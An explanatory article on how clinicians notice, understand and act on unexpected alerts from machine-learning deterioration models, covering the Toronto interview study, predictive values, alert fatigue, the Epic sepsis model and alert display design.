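# How clinicians act on an unexpected alert from a machine-learning model

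## The unexpected alert and the two steps clinicians describe

Many hospitals run prediction models on their patients' records. Such a model is a computer program that uses measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate within a set period. When the estimate crosses a level the hospital chose beforehand, the program alerts the staff. An alert is unexpected when the nurse or doctor in charge thought the patient was safe. These alerts are the most useful kind when the model is right, because nobody was going to act without them, but acting on a wrong one takes time that other patients needed.

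In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked intensive-care staff at a children's hospital in Toronto to imagine a model built into the hospital's electronic records. Every few minutes, the model uses a patient's vital signs to estimate the chance of a cardiac arrest (the heart stops pumping blood) within the next few minutes. In the scenario, the model alerts a clinician that one of their own patients is about to have a cardiac arrest, which the clinician had not suspected.

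The researchers used the answers to describe how clinicians get from such an alert to a decision. Clinicians first understand the prediction, then rationalise it, and act on that basis. In this account, a well-designed screen helps, but some situations require further explanation.

### From vital signs to an alert

Hospitals scored patients' risk of deterioration long before machine learning. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* (Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the older early warning scores work. Each vital sign gets points according to the band it falls in, and the points add up to a total. Because the total treats each sign separately, it doesn't account for the fact that a fast heart rate means something different in a patient with a fever than in one without. It also doesn't show change over time, so a patient who is improving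 can have the same total as one who is getting worse.

A machine-learning model instead learns its rules from data. Developers feed it the records of past patients, some of whom went on to have an arrest, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights until its estimates fit those patients' outcomes. The model can pick up trends and combinations that a points table leaves out. Where studies compared the two approaches, Muralitharan and colleagues found signs that the learned models can be more accurate, although 23 of the 24 studies in their review used old records rather than following patients forward. However, with a learned model there is no points table from which clinicians can read the reason for a high score.

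The intensive-care scenario resembled actual research. A year earlier, Tonekaboni, Mazwi and colleagues (2018) had trained a model on high-frequency recordings from intensive care in *Prediction of Cardiac Arrest from Physiological Signals in the Pediatric ICU*. The model combined a neural network that detects shapes in a signal with another that tracks how the signal changes over time. Of the six signals they tried, heart rate predicted arrest best, and a combined version still worked when some signals were missing. SickKids, the Toronto hospital, has a page on this line of research, *Predicting Cardiopulmonary Arrest In Critically Ill Children*.

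Such a model produces a number, say a 7% chance of arrest. This triggers an alert only because someone decided that a 5% chance was enough to justify interrupting staff. With a lower threshold, the hospital catches more arrests but also interrupts staff over more patients who were fine. Sensitivity is the share of patients heading for an arrest who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of all other patients who do not trigger one.

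Neither figure tells a clinician how likely this particular alert is to be right. For that one needs the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be right, and it depends on how common the event is as well as on the model:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence here is the share of patients who will have the event. Cardiac arrest is rare even among very sick children. In *Predicting cardiac arrests in pediatric intensive care units*, Pollack, Holubkov and colleagues (2018) counted 120 arrests among 10,074 patients at eight institutions, or about 1.2%. Researchers often build models on data with a very different prevalence. For the arrest task in *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* (2026), the researchers picked two similar patients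 without an arrest for each of 532 patients with one, so a third of the patients in the data had an arrest. The table shows how one invented model, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, would perform in both groups.

| | Children's units in Pollack and colleagues | Matched patients in *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,074 | 1,596 |
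| Arrests | 120 | 532 |
| Correct alerts | 96 | 426 |
| False alerts | 498 | 53 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 89% |

The model is the same in each column, but the share of its alerts that are right falls from nine in ten to one in six. Published figures are therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform with a different mix of patients. The 2018 Toronto model reached an average F1 score of 0.83 on patients whom the researchers had held back from training. F1 is a kind of average of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it also changes with the mix of patients and may be different on a ward.

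The table also counts each patient once, whereas the model in the scenario updates its estimate every few minutes. If it updates every five minutes, it produces 288 estimates a day for each bed. Even if only one estimate in a thousand wrongly crossed the threshold, a twenty-bed unit would get about six false alerts a day.

A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the event happens. Of the patients it gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 go on to have the event. A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated, for example if its developers train it on a group in which a third of patients have an arrest, then run it unadjusted in a unit where about one in eighty does.

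The usual explanation for a model's score is a feature attribution, which lists the inputs that raised or lowered the prediction and by how much. The most common method, SHAP, divides the difference between the patient's score and the model's average prediction among the inputs. For example, a rising heart rate might add four percentage points and a normal oxygen level might subtract one. These amounts describe how the model calculated the score, which may not be why the patient is ill.

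### Ten clinicians and two scenarios

Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at The Hospital for Sick Children over three weeks, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Five were senior, meaning they had finished residency (specialist training), and five were still residents. Each interview took 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers held the interviews before the hospital began using any such model, so that they could learn what might go wrong while there was still time to change it. Clinicians in both departments already had experience with early warning systems or other opaque decision tools.

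The interviewers first asked what "explainability" meant to the clinician and what he or she expected of a model. They then presented the scenario. In the version for emergency clinicians, a model ranks arriving patients by urgency, using what staff record at triage (the first quick assessment), and places a patient who appears generally well in a high-risk category. This version was also based on a published model, which its developers tested on nearly 11 million visits to 151 Korean emergency departments. Muralitharan and colleagues record that the model's inputs include age, main complaint, manner of arrival and first vital signs. The emergency clinician has to decide which patient goes first, a different task from responding within minutes to an imminent arrest.

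In both settings the researchers asked clinicians how they would judge whether the alert was valid and how they would act on it for the patient. They also asked how this compared with the way clinicians handle ordinary alarms and risk scores, what they do now when one of those is unexpected, and what they would want to know about the system. The researchers then asked about providing the model's confidence in that prediction, the part of the patient's history that influenced it most, and examples of similar patients, and finally asked which of these would be most useful.

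Tonekaboni and colleagues had defined explainability as a set of measurable attributes that help clinicians calibrate their trust in a model, but the clinicians talked about explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues in light of the model's prediction. Three intensive-care clinicians and one emergency clinician said they wanted to know the variables behind the model's decision. A senior emergency clinician said that when the model departs from the current clinical protocol and nobody knows why, "we are going to be nervous". That is a conflict between the model and a protocol, which is not quite the same as a conflict between the model and a clinician's own impression of a patient. A junior intensive-care clinician said that clinicians can still use "just a number", but that it will carry less weight in the decision than a number whose meaning they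 understand exactly.

However, one senior clinician remarked that when something is on a computer, people assume that "somebody had already figured it out". The researchers took this to mean that for many features of a tool, accuracy matters more than a lengthy explanation. Clinicians cared about sensitivity and specificity when they first took up a tool, but they would keep using it only if it proved right about their own patients often enough to give them "a sense of when it's working and when it's limited". They would accept a model's weaknesses as long as it was clear where and why it fell short.

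### Understanding, then rationalising

In a single sentence, Tonekaboni and colleagues write that once a clinician has a prediction, the thought process that leads to action "appears to consist of two primary steps", understanding the prediction and rationalising it. They apply this to any assistive tool, with or without machine learning. They do not define either term.

Understanding most naturally means grasping what the model predicts, over what period, with what certainty and from what data. In the intensive-care case, the clinician would need to know that the alert predicts cardiac arrest, rather than general decline, within the next few minutes. They would also need to know whether the estimated probability is 30% or 90%, and that it is based only on vital signs, so the model has no information about the drug a nurse gave ten minutes ago. A clinician could understand all of this and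 still not know whether to believe the alert.

Rationalising means finding out whether the prediction makes sense for this patient, with reasons the clinician could give to others. A clinician might ask whether the heart rate is really climbing or a sensor has slipped, whether anything in the child's history makes a sudden arrest plausible, and whether a colleague hearing the case would agree that it called for action.

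Psychologists use "rationalisation" for something close to the opposite, where a person decides out of habit, fear or tiredness and finds respectable reasons afterwards. The difference is whether the reasons could have changed the decision. A clinician who checks the alert against the monitor and the chart has done what the Toronto researchers seem to mean, whether they find nothing to support it and take no further action or find a falling blood pressure and call for help. But a clinician who dismisses the alert because it is the ninth that night, and later writes that the patient looked well, has rationalised in the psychologist's sense. The two can be hard to tell apart, even in an interview, because both clinicians can give reasons when asked. The interviewees' emphasis on justifying decisions to colleagues is consistent with either.

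The authors report that clinicians believe careful visualisation and presentation can further their understanding of the model. They link the importance of this to the immediacy of the clinical picture and to "multiple competing attentional demands". Someone watching several patients needs a display they can take in quickly, and the emergency clinicians described their department as a place where "there are a thousand things going on at once". The authors themselves conclude that good visualisation is sometimes "not enough" and that only additional explanation can then fill the gap in the clinician's workflow.

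They do not list those situations or say where in the workflow the gap lies. The passage connects visualisation only with understanding, but it asks explanations to help with both understanding and rationalising. The wording leaves room for a reading in which the display serves understanding, the explanation serves rationalising, and the gap lies between them, but that reading goes further than the authors did. The five classes of explanation they go on to propose, from lists of influential inputs to confidence scores, do not settle the question either.

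### How far ten interviews reach

The researchers inferred the two steps, and the word "appears" is theirs. None of the clinicians they quote describes going through one step and then the other. The quotations do support the claim that these clinicians wanted to know what lay behind a prediction and disliked discrepancies they could not explain, but that leaves room to doubt that the two steps happen in sequence.

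Clinicians may not follow these two steps in a real emergency. They were responding to scenarios, without a child in front of them, and people are not very good at predicting what they will do under such pressure. When an arrest may be minutes away, the obvious response is to go to the bedside and look, which takes little effort and may show whether the alert is right sooner than any screen would. Tonekaboni and colleagues list returning to the bedside, ordering tests and intervening as choices that knowing the model's reasons would inform, but in practice clinicians may well go to the bedside first and reason afterward. Much depends on how early the alert arrives. *Predicting Cardiac Arrest in Children with Heart Disease* describes another intensive care model, whose performance peaked one hour before the arrest, and an hour leaves far more time for two deliberate steps than a few minutes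 do.

The participants were a convenience sample of people familiar with machine-learning tools for the clinic, and the paper acknowledges that most had a reasonable knowledge of such systems, some through research. People who already know that a model has inputs and weights will naturally ask about them, while a night nurse who has never heard of either might ask something else or just ring the doctor. The lead author had also built the cardiac-arrest model that the intensive-care scenario drew on, and the interviewers asked whether particular kinds of extra information would be helpful. It is easy to say yes when getting the information takes no time and no other patient is waiting. The paper does not discuss the lead author's role or these questions among its limitations.

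The Toronto researchers defend their sample of ten by arguing that the interviews had reached saturation, the point at which new ones add nothing new on the main theme. They cite Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2016), *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, for the expectation that this happens after about ten interviews. In that study's set of 25 interviews, nine were enough to bring out the range of topics, but it took 16 to 24 to reach meaning saturation, a fuller understanding of those topics. A claim about the order in which people think surely requires meaning saturation. Across the five interview studies in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, it took between 15 and 23 interviews for 90% of the codes (the labels that researchers attach to passages) to appear. Mixed groups probably need more interviews than uniform ones, according to *Characterising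 and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*. The Toronto sample mixed two departments and two levels of seniority, leaving at most a handful of people in each combination.

The authors called their study an exploratory pilot, were open that it covered only prediction tasks in two departments, and planned a broader one. The two steps and the gap that a display leaves are a starting hypothesis from 2019, not an established description of how clinicians think.

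This hypothesis can be tested. If understanding and rationalising are separate, some clinicians should be able to state exactly what an alert means and still reject it because they lack a reason for it, and a clearer screen should hardly change their minds. If further explanation fills a gap that the screen leaves, adding it should improve what clinicians do with the alert, not only make them more comfortable. The Toronto interviews did not compare displays or observe decisions about real patients, so they don't show whether either prediction is true. Testing the predictions requires later interviews, experiments and deployments on working wards.

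## Noticing the alert on a busy ward

Before a clinician can act on an alert, somebody on the ward has to notice it, usually while doing something for another patient. The Toronto account doesn't cover this step, because it begins with a clinician who already has the prediction.

### Alarms, interruptions and missing information

In intensive care, an alert competes mainly with alarms, the sounds and lights that a bedside device gives off when a measurement such as heart rate leaves its normal range. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues, 2024) analysed the alarm logs of four units at a Berlin hospital over 113 days in the winter of 2020–21. The two ordinary units had about 122 alarms per bed per day, and the two temporary units for COVID-19 patients had about 151. At the lower rate, a 20-bed unit would have an alarm every 35 seconds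 on average. The staff heard more alarms than these figures show, because the analysis left out ventilators, dialysis machines and drug pumps.

Most of these alarms need no response. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025), fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable, meaning that staff should step in within a certain time to stop the patient getting worse. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (Gim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which 15% of monitor alarms were clinically relevant and fewer than 6% of all device alarms led anyone to call a doctor. Many alarms stop before a nurse could reach the bed. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less.

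On general wards, people interrupt nurses more often than machines do. The 261 ward nurses surveyed for *Work interruptions and nurse turnover intention mediated by burnout* (2026) ranked sudden requests from patients first, requests from families second, several requests at once third, and equipment alarms fourth. In a South Korean survey about medication rounds, *Frequency and Associated Factors of Interruptions During the Medication Administration Process* (2025), 30% of nurses said patients' sudden demands interrupted them at least three or four times a day, while under 6% said the same of equipment alarms.

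*Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses* (2025) reports published rates of 0.4 to 13.9 interruptions an hour, a range so wide that researchers were probably counting different things. For *Interruptions and multitasking in anaesthesia nursing* (2026), observers timed nurses for 47 hours and counted 3.74 interruptions an hour, which lasted 36 seconds on average and took up only about 3% of the time. However, the nurses' main tasks lasted less than two minutes each, so they seldom had a long undisturbed stretch to think about a puzzling alert. Anaesthesia nurses usually have one patient at a time, whereas ward nurses have several.

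A nurse caring for several patients may not know the one flagged by an alert well. Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, reviewed 50 studies of what health workers think gets in the way of treating sepsis. Staff mentioned having only brief contact with each patient and not knowing what was normal for them, especially when the patient could not speak. Someone in that position can't easily tell whether an unexpected alert is wrong or they have missed something.

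### How often an alert is right

This example uses an invented ward. Over 1,000 patient-days (one patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day), 20 patients deteriorate. The model has a sensitivity of 60%, so it alerts staff to 12 of them and misses eight. At a specificity of 95%, it also produces false alerts on 5% of the other 980 patient-days, or 49. The second column uses a specificity of 90%. The last three rows assume 30 full beds and ten minutes of staff time per alert to read it, check the chart and see the patient.

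| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 12 | 12 |
| False alerts | 49 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% (about one in five) | 11% (about one in nine) |
| Alerts per day on the ward | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Staff minutes per day | 18 | 33 |
| Staff minutes per correct alert | 51 | 92 |

A drop of five percentage points in specificity doubles the false alerts, because nearly all patient-days pass without an event.

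Most wards could probably manage eighteen minutes a day if the alerts came at quiet moments and each patient triggered no more than one a day. But when a model updates every few minutes, a patient whose score stays high can trigger the same alert repeatedly.

Unexpected alerts could do the most good, but they are also more likely to be false than alerts that confirm what staff already think. Suppose that staff on the ward with 95% specificity were already worried about six of the 12 flagged patients who deteriorate and ten of the 49 who don't. Of the other 45 alerts, only six are correct, or 13%, compared with 20% of all alerts. The same will happen wherever clinicians' own suspicions are better than chance.

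### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known real example is a model that predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

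The model produced alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would need to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert.

The figures look even worse for a clinician who had not suspected sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly. That is about one in 38 stays with an alert, and in the rest the patient either did not have sepsis or got antibiotics promptly.

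Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who will have the event than to one who won't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Singh attributed the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis. Its developers had used billing codes and dated the start of the illness to when a clinician intervened. A model trained on those data partly predicts when clinicians will suspect sepsis, which is of little use for the patients they overlook.

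In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four US health systems. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version as of August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

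These percentages count each patient once per stay, and an alert can count as correct even if the sepsis starts days later. A nurse who receives an alert mostly needs to know about the next few hours. When each score was counted separately, only 3% to 5% of those above the threshold came within 12 hours before sepsis. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each such case.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap at three hospitals near Boston. The positive predictive value was 14.5% when they counted patients and about 4% when they counted predictions, which means 24 false alerts for each correct one. They argue that counting patients makes a model look better than it is, because it ignores false alerts raised long before sepsis begins and because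 patients without sepsis often go home within hours, leaving the model little time to raise false alerts about them.

In the evaluation at the four health systems, staff were already receiving the alerts, which may have led them to order more cultures and antibiotics. The researchers identified sepsis partly from those orders, so the model could look more accurate than it is. The Boston hospitals avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff, but they tested the general version of the model without adjusting it to their patients. It would probably have done better if they had.

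Other sepsis alerts vary just as much. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) reports positive predictive values from 5.8% to 54% for alerts in emergency departments.

### Why staff stop responding

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond to alerts late, poorly or not at all after many that required no action. Part of it may be sensible learning rather than tiredness. If eight of the last nine alerts were false, a nurse will usually lose nothing by finishing giving out medicines before looking at the next one. Repeated alerts strengthen this habit, since a fifth alert about the same patient seldom contains anything new. The habit is a mistake only when the alert is correct, and the nurse can't know that without looking.

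Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One was overload, in which clinicians have too much work and too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other was desensitisation, in which they respond less the longer they have been seeing the same alert. The study used records of drug warnings and care reminders from outpatient clinics. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit, and a further 10% less likely with each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The researchers found no evidence that workload by itself made a difference, or that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a new alert.

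The study's findings support the idea that the number and repetition of alerts matter, but give less support to the idea that people wear down over time. However, the study looked at outpatient visits, which are very different from night shifts on a ward, and its clinicians were not watching for cardiac arrest.

The hospital evidence points the same way but is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift said they became less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who got fewer than ten. The loss of vigilance was self-reported, and shifts with many alerts presumably differ in other ways. In the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts found mostly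 negative effects, and staff in some hospitals had deliberately turned the alarms off. The Berlin staff reported more alarm fatigue in the units with more alarms, but those units also had many dying patients, and most of their staff were new to the alarm system.

A hospital can't rely on asking staff whether they feel fatigued, either. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said the alerts there were not effective and staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". A low fatigue score could mean that the alerts are good or that staff have stopped relying on them.

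### Choosing how the alert arrives

Hospitals can reduce the burden in several ways, each of which costs something.

The most obvious way to reduce false warnings is to raise the alert threshold. Gonem, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration*, measured the effect on respiratory patients in Nottingham, using the points-based score that British hospitals rely on. When they raised the threshold from five points to seven, false warnings fell from 16.5% to 5.2% of all sets of observations. But the score then flagged only 47% of the observations taken within a day before death or intensive-care admission, down from 74%. A statistical model that also used trends had about the same sensitivity as the five-point threshold, but gave false warnings on only 11.1% of observations. Better models reduce the trade-off, but somebody still has to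 decide how many more missed patients to accept in exchange for fewer false warnings.

Hospitals can't copy each other's alert thresholds. In the four health systems that tested Epic's second version, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes agreeing with staff on an alert budget, the number of alerts they will accept, before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive-care unit scores each patient six times a day, producing 120 scores. If staff will accept two alerts a day, no more than 1.7% of the scores may cross the threshold. But a budget chosen to suit staff may leave some patients without a warning.

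The hospital has to decide who receives the alert. The bedside nurse is closest to the patient but gets interrupted the most, and often needs a doctor's order before starting treatment. The doctor can give the order but may be on another ward. Some hospitals send alerts to a separate nurse who filters them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes one such programme, Sepsis Watch. This arrangement means fewer interruptions for everyone else, but the hospital has to pay for the post, and the extra step takes time. That delay may matter. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) cites a study at five hospitals in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose sepsis alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The study did not randomise response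 times, so these patients may have differed from the others in other ways.

An alert can also be interruptive or passive. An interruptive alert opens on the screen and the clinician has to deal with it, so it is hard to miss but breaks into other work. A passive alert might be a coloured mark on the patient list, which is easy to overlook when nobody is already worried about the patient. Staff in the studies that Draeger and colleagues reviewed advised against "hard stops", which block the clinician from continuing until they respond. A compromise is to interrupt only for the highest scores, but patients just below that threshold then get only a passive alert.

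Hospitals can also suppress alerts about patients whom staff are already treating. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* (2022) removed alerts for patients who were already on drugs against infection, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest doing the same while a team is resuscitating someone. Staff already know about these patients, so this mostly removes expected alerts and leaves the unexpected ones. However, a patient on the wrong antibiotic could then get worse without setting off an alert.

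A cruder method is to mute all further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend this because an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts, although the remaining ones were no more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause, the AUC across individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. They think this is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, and the pause then hides the later, correct one. A hospital could perhaps allow a new alert during the pause if the score rises further, though staff would then get more alerts.

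Alerts can also come at a bad time. In the Boston data, 13.6% of the predictions in the first two hours after arrival were above the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Staff are busy admitting the patient during those first hours. Delaying the alerts would avoid interrupting them, but 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival. An alert that appears whenever someone opens the patient's chart usually interrupts a clinician who opened it for a different reason. One hospital interviewee said that in such cases the alert's subject "right then is not a priority".

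Alerts can also come too early. In the cardiac-arrest model that Gim and colleagues tested, the score often crossed the threshold long before the 12-hour period it was meant to predict. The first crossing came a median of about three days before the arrest. When the researchers counted those early scores as false, the positive predictive value at one threshold fell from 33% to 13%. Two of the five authors work for the company that makes the model, but the paper reports both figures. An early warning might still help a doctor plan the patient's care, but a nurse who rushes to the bed will find that the patient is not in cardiac arrest, and may respond more slowly next time.

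### How much explanation staff can read

Observers who timed interruptions among anaesthesia nurses found that they lasted 36 seconds on average. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a nurse could read roughly 140 words in that time if she didn't also open the chart or look at the patient. In a 20-bed unit with Berlin's alarm rate, another alarm would go off at about the time she finished. If the alert warned of an imminent cardiac arrest, she would probably go straight to the bedside instead of reading.

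Staff in the studies that Draeger and colleagues reviewed wanted both explanations of the alerts and fewer alerts. Fewer alerts would give them more time to read about each one. On the invented ward, if each explanation took one minute to read, staff would spend about five minutes reading for each correct alert at 95% specificity, and about nine minutes at 90%. Most of that reading would concern patients who were fine, so an explanation would need to help staff recognise a false alert quickly as well as make correct alerts more convincing.

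## Understanding the output: what a good display does

A nurse with half a minute for an alert may spend most of it working out what the number on the screen means. This is the understanding step in the Toronto account. If the screen shows only "8%", she can't tell what might happen to the patient, or whether to expect it in ten minutes or by tomorrow evening.

Suppose the screen instead shows the estimate with information that the bare number leaves out. The text reads "8% risk of cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (ward average 1%)". A small chart shows that the estimate has risen from 3% since early morning, with a shaded range of 5% to 12% around the latest value. A line underneath gives the age of the measurements: one minute for heart rate, 25 minutes for blood pressure and nine hours for blood tests.

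| Question | What the screen can show | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of what? | The event, in words staff already use | Taking a general warning for a diagnosis |
| Within what time? | The period, next to the percentage | Rushing to a patient whose risk is spread over a day, or the reverse |
| Compared with whom? | The percentage beside the ward average, with a band for low, medium or high | Dismissing 8% as low when it is eight times the average |
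| Rising or falling? | A line of past estimates on a labelled axis | Treating a recovering patient and a worsening one alike |
| How certain? | A range around the estimate, and the reason if it is wide | Relying on an estimate that rests on missing data |
| From data how old? | The time of each measurement | Mistaking a new calculation for new measurements |

### What the number refers to

Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, showed prototype screens to seven physicians and eight nurses and interviewed each for about an hour. The screens combined patients' clinical data with scores from eCART, an existing model that predicts deterioration. The first versions had separate scores for different problems, such as sepsis and breathing trouble. One physician could imagine a surgeon treating a high cardiovascular score as a diagnosis and calling a cardiologist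 when the patient was actually bleeding. After seven interviews, the researchers switched to a single score for general deterioration. A single score avoids suggesting a false diagnosis, but it gives the clinician less help in finding out what is wrong.

Unfamiliar terms slow readers down too. For *Engaging Multidisciplinary Clinical Users in the Design* (2023), Helman, Terry and colleagues held six focus groups with 23 intensive-care clinicians about a screen that forecasts instability. The screen described the patient's condition under headings such as "arterial tone", roughly how tightly the arteries are squeezing. One physician said they understood the concept but would never ask about it in those words on a ward round.

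A good display states the period a risk covers as clearly as the event it predicts. *Development and Usability of ADappt* describes a tool for dementia clinics that estimates whether mild memory problems will progress to dementia. For one fictional patient, a 67-year-old woman, the tool gives a 13% chance of progression within one year and a 47% chance within three. A doctor who saw only one of these figures could easily apply it to the wrong period. The periods are shorter on a ward, but they matter there too, because a 20% risk over the next ten minutes calls for a different response from a 20% risk over the next day.

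Clinicians consulted about the dementia tool preferred percentages to a risk table or a bar chart, which they couldn't take in at a glance. Percentiles are harder to interpret because the reader has to know which group the patient is ranked against. On a ward where most patients have a risk below 1%, someone at the 95th percentile might have a risk of only 3%, but a hurried reader could mistake this for a 95% chance of cardiac arrest. A ratio such as "eight times the average" sounds alarming even if the average is one in ten thousand. Showing the percentage and the average together avoids both problems, provided the model is well calibrated. If it isn't, the percentage will look more exact than it is, and a broad band such as "high" would be less misleading.

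Bands help most on a list of patients, where a clinician is deciding whom to see first. But two patients with nearly the same risk can fall on opposite sides of a boundary and look very different, so the number should stay next to the colour. The colours also need to match the ones staff already know. A physician told Butler and colleagues that clinicians rely on the colours and bold type in their usual record system to direct their attention. The physician said a different scheme would force them to make a "cognitive brain switch", which they would not do in a stressful moment.

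Clinicians also want to know what the score is for. One of Butler's physicians assumed that a score on the screen indicated what to worry about, but would read the same information as an account of the calculation if the screen presented it as an explanation of why the score was three. Another would not use a general score to judge whether a treatment was working. After giving fluids for low blood pressure, this physician would check the blood pressure itself, since it wasn't clear that the model had taken the fluids into account. A short label such as "for finding patients who need review" could prevent clinicians from using the score to judge treatment.

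Some evidence on stating an alert's purpose comes from a different kind of alert. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* compared a redesigned reminder to prescribe beta blockers for heart failure with a commercial version. In interviews, clinicians generally preferred the redesign because they could quickly see what it was for, although five of the 21 preferred the commercial one, two of them because it was shorter. Six of the 15 clinicians who had received the redesigned alert remembered it, compared with none of those who had received the commercial one. The other nine did not remember the redesigned alert even after the interviewers showed them a picture of it.

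### Trends and the age of the data

Clinicians in these studies agree more about trends than about any other display element. One physician told Butler and colleagues that a high score probably wouldn't get their attention "if it's going down," because they would look at the patients who were getting worse. Helman's participants asked the designers to move the trends to the left of the screen, where people start reading. They particularly liked seeing vital signs, treatments and predicted risk side by side. In most record systems, they have to switch between several pages to see all three. With the treatments in view, a clinician can tell whether a patient's blood pressure recovered without a drug or only after one.

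How far back the trend should go depends on the ward. One of Butler's physicians wanted about three days in intensive care and about eight hours in an emergency department. Helman's group added a three-day view. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes an intensive-care display with eight hours of heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. Each is drawn over a grey area that marks the normal range, so a nurse can see at once whether a value is abnormal and whether it is changing.

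A trend line can mislead as well. A rise from 1% to 2% looks alarming on a vertical axis that runs from 0% to 3%, while a rise from 5% to 15% is barely visible on one that runs from 0% to 100%. Helman's participants asked for clearer axis labels, and one physician couldn't tell whether a red line on the chart was a target. Direction matters less than some of these comments suggest. A patient whose risk has fallen from 40% to 30% is still in much more danger than one whose risk has risen from 1% to 2%, so a clinician who looks only for rising lines will attend to the wrong patient first.

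The age of the data is easy to overlook because the score is usually new. A model that recalculates every five minutes may still be using a blood test from the previous evening. Helman's group added a "last updated" time for the predictions, but a recent time there could make a reader more confident in an old blood test. Each important measurement therefore needs its own time. Butler's interviewees suggested simply greying out results more than 24 hours old. The researchers had tried a more elaborate "comet graph", in which colour and tail length showed the age and spread of the values, but it was unpopular. One participant wasn't used to such graphs and tended to skip them.

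### Showing how certain the model is

An estimate of 8% already reflects uncertainty about the patient. The range of 5% to 12% shows how far off the estimate itself might be, either because the model learned from too few similar patients or because some of this patient's measurements are noisy or missing. Two patients can both have an estimate of 20%, one with a range of 18% to 22% and the other 5% to 50%.

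Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, asked five clinicians at a children's hospital how they would use information about a model's uncertainty. Their example was the Toronto cardiac-arrest model from 2018, which they describe as continuously estimating the chance of an arrest within ten minutes. The clinicians saw three hand-drawn sketches of a risk line. The first showed uncertainty as a cloud around the line, like an ordinary confidence interval. The second used size to highlight periods of low uncertainty, and the third used colour to highlight periods of high uncertainty.

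All five clinicians preferred the cloud sketch at first, because they could see the value and its error. But when they discussed how each sketch might affect their plans, the cloud mostly led them to talk about the score alone. The second sketch, which two of them found unintuitive, got all five talking about how the score and its uncertainty were related. They all distrusted the third because its changes in colour reminded them of a faulty monitor.

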